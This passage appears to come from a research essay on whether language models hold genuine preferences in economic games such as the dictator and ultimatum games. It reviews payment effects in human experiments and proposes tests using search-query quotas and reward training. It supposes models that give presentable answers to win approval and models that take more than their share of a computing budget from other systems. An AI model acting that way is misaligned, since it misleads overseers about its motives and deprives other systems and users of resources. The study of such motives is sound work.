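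Payment had a much larger effect on the gap between the ultimatum offer and the dictator gift. On the table's averages, paid players offered 16.5 percentage points more than they gave as dictators, while unpaid players offered only 2.3 points more. An experimenter who had only the unpaid results would conclude that these people make fair offers almost entirely out of generosity. A small gap between a language model's offers and gifts may therefore be due more to the missing payment than to the model.

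Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, argues that most modern experiments compare two treatments, so the bias that matters is how much the lack of payment changes the difference between them. Economists who defend unpaid experiments often show that average choices hardly differ with and without payment, which doesn't measure this bias. In the experiment by Amir and colleagues, payment moved ultimatum offers by less than 4 points but changed the difference between treatments by 14.

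In the £5 experiment, a third group of dictators had a one-in-ten chance of being paid. They gave 42.4%, almost the same as the dictators who played for no money. A one-in-ten chance of £5 is worth 50p on average, so even a real reward can be too small to outweigh a player's other motives.

In the £1 experiment, unpaid dictators also gave away about half of the money more often than paid dictators did, and all of it slightly less often. *Imagine being a nice guy* reports a similar pattern, in which low real stakes reduced equal choices and increased both spiteful and generous ones. Many language models also favor the even split, so they look more like unpaid people than like the paid subjects they are usually compared with.

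The evidence on ultimatum offers is not entirely consistent. In *Hypothetical and Real Incentives in the Ultimatum Game* (Gillis and Hettler, 2007), students played ten rounds over $10. First-round offers did not differ significantly, but over all rounds paid students offered about $4.00 and unpaid students about $3.29. Whether students had already played another game explains this difference at least as well as whether they were paid. The two groups that had played another game offered about $4, although only one of them was paid. The two groups that started with the ultimatum game were both unpaid and offered about $3.

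Calling a payoff "hypothetical" doesn't reliably remove it in human experiments either, because people don't always believe what the instructions say about payment. Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 299 people how likely it was that anyone would receive the money. Of those who had read that payments were hypothetical, fewer than 30% were sure that nobody would. The wording "the money you earn is not real" convinced about 70%, and these people gave £2.03 out of £5, compared with £1.64 among those who had read "hypothetical".

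Two assumptions used to defend hypothetical choices in studies of people do not carry over easily to language models. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who relied on such choices, assumed in 1979 that people often know how they would act in a real situation and have no special reason to disguise their preferences. A model has no experience of spending its own money to help it guess how it would act. It may also have a reason to give a presentable answer, because its training rewarded answers that people liked. Cook and colleagues warn that a model may pass up a better payoff to seem fair or helpful.

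### Four readings of the same choice

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a 2026 paper on bargaining between models, raises the general question of what a model's behavior in an economic game is evidence of. The behavior has at least four possible explanations: the model may value the payoff, play the part of a human who would value it, follow a norm of fairness or helpfulness that it learned in training, or recall how the published games turned out.

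The table gives what each reading predicts for a dictator who initially divides its own money.

| Reading | The money belongs to a stranger instead | The stake grows | The wording changes but the payoffs don't | The recipient changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the payoff | Stops favoring the owner's account | Gives the same share or less | No change | No change, unless it also values the recipient's payoff |
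| Plays a human | Stops favoring it, as most people would | Gives a little less, as people tend to | Changes where people's choices would | Gives more to a friend than to a stranger |
| Follows a norm | No change | No change | Changes if the task no longer looks like sharing or helping | Fairness gives everyone half, while helpfulness favors the user |
| Recalls the games | No change while the game is recognizable | No change, or the published effect | Changes once the game is unrecognizable | Changes only if experiments with that recipient are well known |

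No own-payoff experiment with dollars can distinguish a model that values money from one that is imitating a person who does, because a good imitation makes nearly the same choices. Offering the model GPU cores instead helps somewhat, since most people have little use for them. But a model has probably read plenty of fiction about computers that want more power, and could be imitating one of those computers.

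A fairness norm is also hard to distinguish from recall of the published games, because both produce an even split in the textbook dictator game. Disguising the game makes it harder for a model to recognize, but it also removes the cues that would trigger a norm about sharing. Cook and colleagues compare a model that recognizes a game to an economics student, and say they did not try to separate the model's knowledge of the game from its preferences.

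Unfamiliar games would help more than disguised famous ones. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), models played all 144 games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes without ties. Only a few of these games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have famous solutions that a model could recall. According to the paper, two models can also make the same choice through different internal processes, so even matching results across many games wouldn't show that they have the same motive.

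Raising the stakes only partly separates these readings. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. In one of them, the second player earns 90 points by defecting against a cooperative partner and 45 by cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated 80% of the time when a point was worth $50 and 90% when it was worth $5,000, so it passed up $225,000 at least as readily as $2,250. This counts against a strong interest in the money, but it is consistent with both a norm of returning favors and recall of the usual advice to cooperate with cooperators. The same result could also come from a model that has an interest in money but doesn't treat the payoffs in the prompt as real.

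An even split in the dictator game does not rule out self-interest. If high ratings from people served a model's interests, so could giving away half of an imaginary $10, since the model would lose nothing and look kind. A selfish split doesn't establish self-interest either, because a model may give nothing simply because that is the textbook solution to the game or because it is playing a selfish character.

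### Does a model need to want anything?

Cook and colleagues write that language models "don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient". They think that training on human text and feedback gives models tendencies that resemble preferences, and that a utility function describes those tendencies compactly. This makes their estimates easier to defend, because they can use a formula to predict that a model will split the pot evenly without claiming anything about what it feels.

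The inference from "not sentient" to "wants nothing" is less certain. Some philosophers define a desire as a state that leads its owner to act in whatever ways seem likely to bring something about. On that definition, a system without feelings could have desires, and experiments could test for them. The definition is also demanding, because a model that keeps the money under one wording of the game and gives it away under another isn't reliably pursuing anything.

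Measuring selfish behavior is also useful in practice, even if we don't know what causes it. Suppose a company lets a model divide a computing budget between its own tasks and those of other systems. If the model regularly takes too much, the other systems run short, whether the cause is desire, imitation or habit.

That case assumes that choices in games predict choices elsewhere. Smith called this assumption parallelism. He held that laboratory results carry over to other settings when the relevant conditions are similar, and that researchers should check this with evidence from outside the laboratory. The early evidence for language models is discouraging, because the weights that Abels and colleagues estimated from choice tests predicted play poorly even in other simple games. A model's gift in a dictator game is therefore weak evidence about how it would divide a computing budget.

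### Trying harder for a preferred outcome

People show what they want by working for it as well as by choosing it. Researchers used this idea to test whether the preferences that language models report affect their behavior. They first had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes. The choices were coherent, and most models preferred, for example, saving more lives to saving fewer.

The researchers then gave the models writing tasks, such as persuasive essays and grant abstracts, and framed each task as a competition in which a win would lead to a stated outcome. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own preferences. Three other language models judged which text was better, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts.

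No model reliably wrote better for the outcomes it preferred on any task. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the writing. The models could do better, because telling them to use maximum care improved all four kinds of text. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" improved the essays and grant abstracts.

The models may have assumed that the outcomes were fictional. The researchers reply that the models wrote worse when the same kind of prompt included a harmful outcome, such as funding research into bioweapons. This shows that the models took the outcomes into account, but safety training could make a model react to the mention of bioweapons even if it doesn't believe that anyone will build them.

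Another objection is that equal effort can be a norm. A conscientious translator works as carefully for a client she dislikes as for one she admires, but she still has preferences. The result therefore weakens the inference from stated choices to desires that drive behavior, but it doesn't show that the models have no desires. Most of the outcomes described were also benefits to others, so the experiment tested for self-interest only indirectly.

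When Belotti and colleagues promised models money for each correct answer, accuracy didn't change. Some of their tasks could not have revealed an effect. The models already solved every addition problem without payment, so they had no room to improve. Accuracy was only about 25% on Sudoku and 27% on counting zeros, but an incentive won't help a model that lacks the ability to count the zeros. A good test of effort needs a task on which trying harder improves the result, and the writing tasks met that requirement.

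### A payoff that the model can check

A better experiment would give the model something it can use before the episode ends. Suppose two AI agents each have to solve 20 puzzles for the same user. Each puzzle requires a search query, and neither agent has enough queries. The model being tested is one of the agents, and it has to divide ten more queries between their two accounts.

The two versions differ only in whether one of the two accounts belongs to the model or both belong to other agents. The user benefits equally whoever solves a puzzle, and the prompt says that all the agents are equally capable, so helpfulness gives the model no reason to favor itself.

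The model receives the queries immediately. It can look up its new quota and run searches until it reaches the limit, whereas the model that was promised tokens had no way to check whether it received them. A few practice rounds would let the model playing for queries see that its settings take effect, which would give it some of the experience that human subjects have with being paid.

In the non-social control, the model chooses either four or six extra queries for itself, with no other agent involved. It should take six and use them. If it leaves them unused, the researchers have no reason to treat the queries as a payoff.

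The researchers should also vary whether the queries are useful. In half of the runs, all of the puzzles are already solved, so more queries are worthless. If K is the number of queries that go to the first account, self-interest would appear as a positive value of

(K for itself − K for another agent, when useful) − (K for itself − K for another agent, when useless)

Suppose the model gives the first account 7 queries when it owns the account and 5 when another agent does. When the queries are useless, it gives 5.5 and 5. Ownership then adds 2 queries when they are useful and 0.5 when they are useless, so the score is the difference, 1.5. The 0.5 looks like a habit, since the model has no use for it, while the other 1.5 depend on what the queries can do. A model that always splits evenly or always gives everything to the first account would score zero.

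The task should look like an ordinary quota setting rather than a game from an economics journal. However, Cook and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by George Gui and Olivier Toubia that experimenters should tell models openly what varies between conditions. Otherwise, a model may fill in missing details differently in each condition. For example, it may assume that another agent's puzzles are more urgent than its own. Stating the deadlines, the value of the puzzles and the agents' abilities in every version would reduce this risk without naming the game.

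Even a clear positive result would leave some doubt about the motive. The model might be imitating an employee who hoards her department's budget, but another agent would still lose real resources, so the practical concern about selfish behavior would apply in full. The model might also keep the queries only to finish its assigned task, not for their own sake. Researchers could partly address this by letting the model solve the puzzles with the other agent's help. A model that only wanted the puzzles solved would then have less reason to keep the queries.

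### Training a model on the payoff

Researchers could also try to create the missing incentive through training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the score were the dictator's payoff, keeping all $10 would score 10 and an even split would score 5. After enough training, the model would probably keep everything.

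During this training, the choice does affect the model, by changing how it will answer later. But the model can't spend or use the score. A rat works for food because it was hungry before the experiment began, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of hunger.

The training would also equally reward a model that works out which choice pays the most and one that has only learned to keep everything. The pie game would distinguish them, because there the other player picks one of the two accounts. A model that has only learned to keep everything would put the whole pot in one account, and the other player would take it, leaving the model with nothing. A model that pursues the payoff would split the pot evenly.

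Changing who owns the payoff would show whose payoff the model pursues. If it does as much to enlarge a stranger's account as its own, training has taught it to maximize a number in the prompt rather than to pursue its own interest.

Training on examples is even less likely to give a model an incentive. In supervised fine-tuning, the method used in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, a model learns to reproduce sample answers. It could learn to choose like a selfish player without a payoff ever affecting it.

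Still, a disposition that comes from training can be more than a habit. Hunger is a real motive, even though people have it because natural selection favored ancestors who acted on it. If a trained model pursued its own payoff in unfamiliar games, changed its approach when the rules changed and ignored the payoffs of strangers, it would be hard to deny that it had acquired something like an interest in the payoff. But once training stopped, the payoff would again be only words in a prompt. Unlike a worker, who eventually quits if her employer stops paying her, the model would go on keeping the $10 until someone retrained it.
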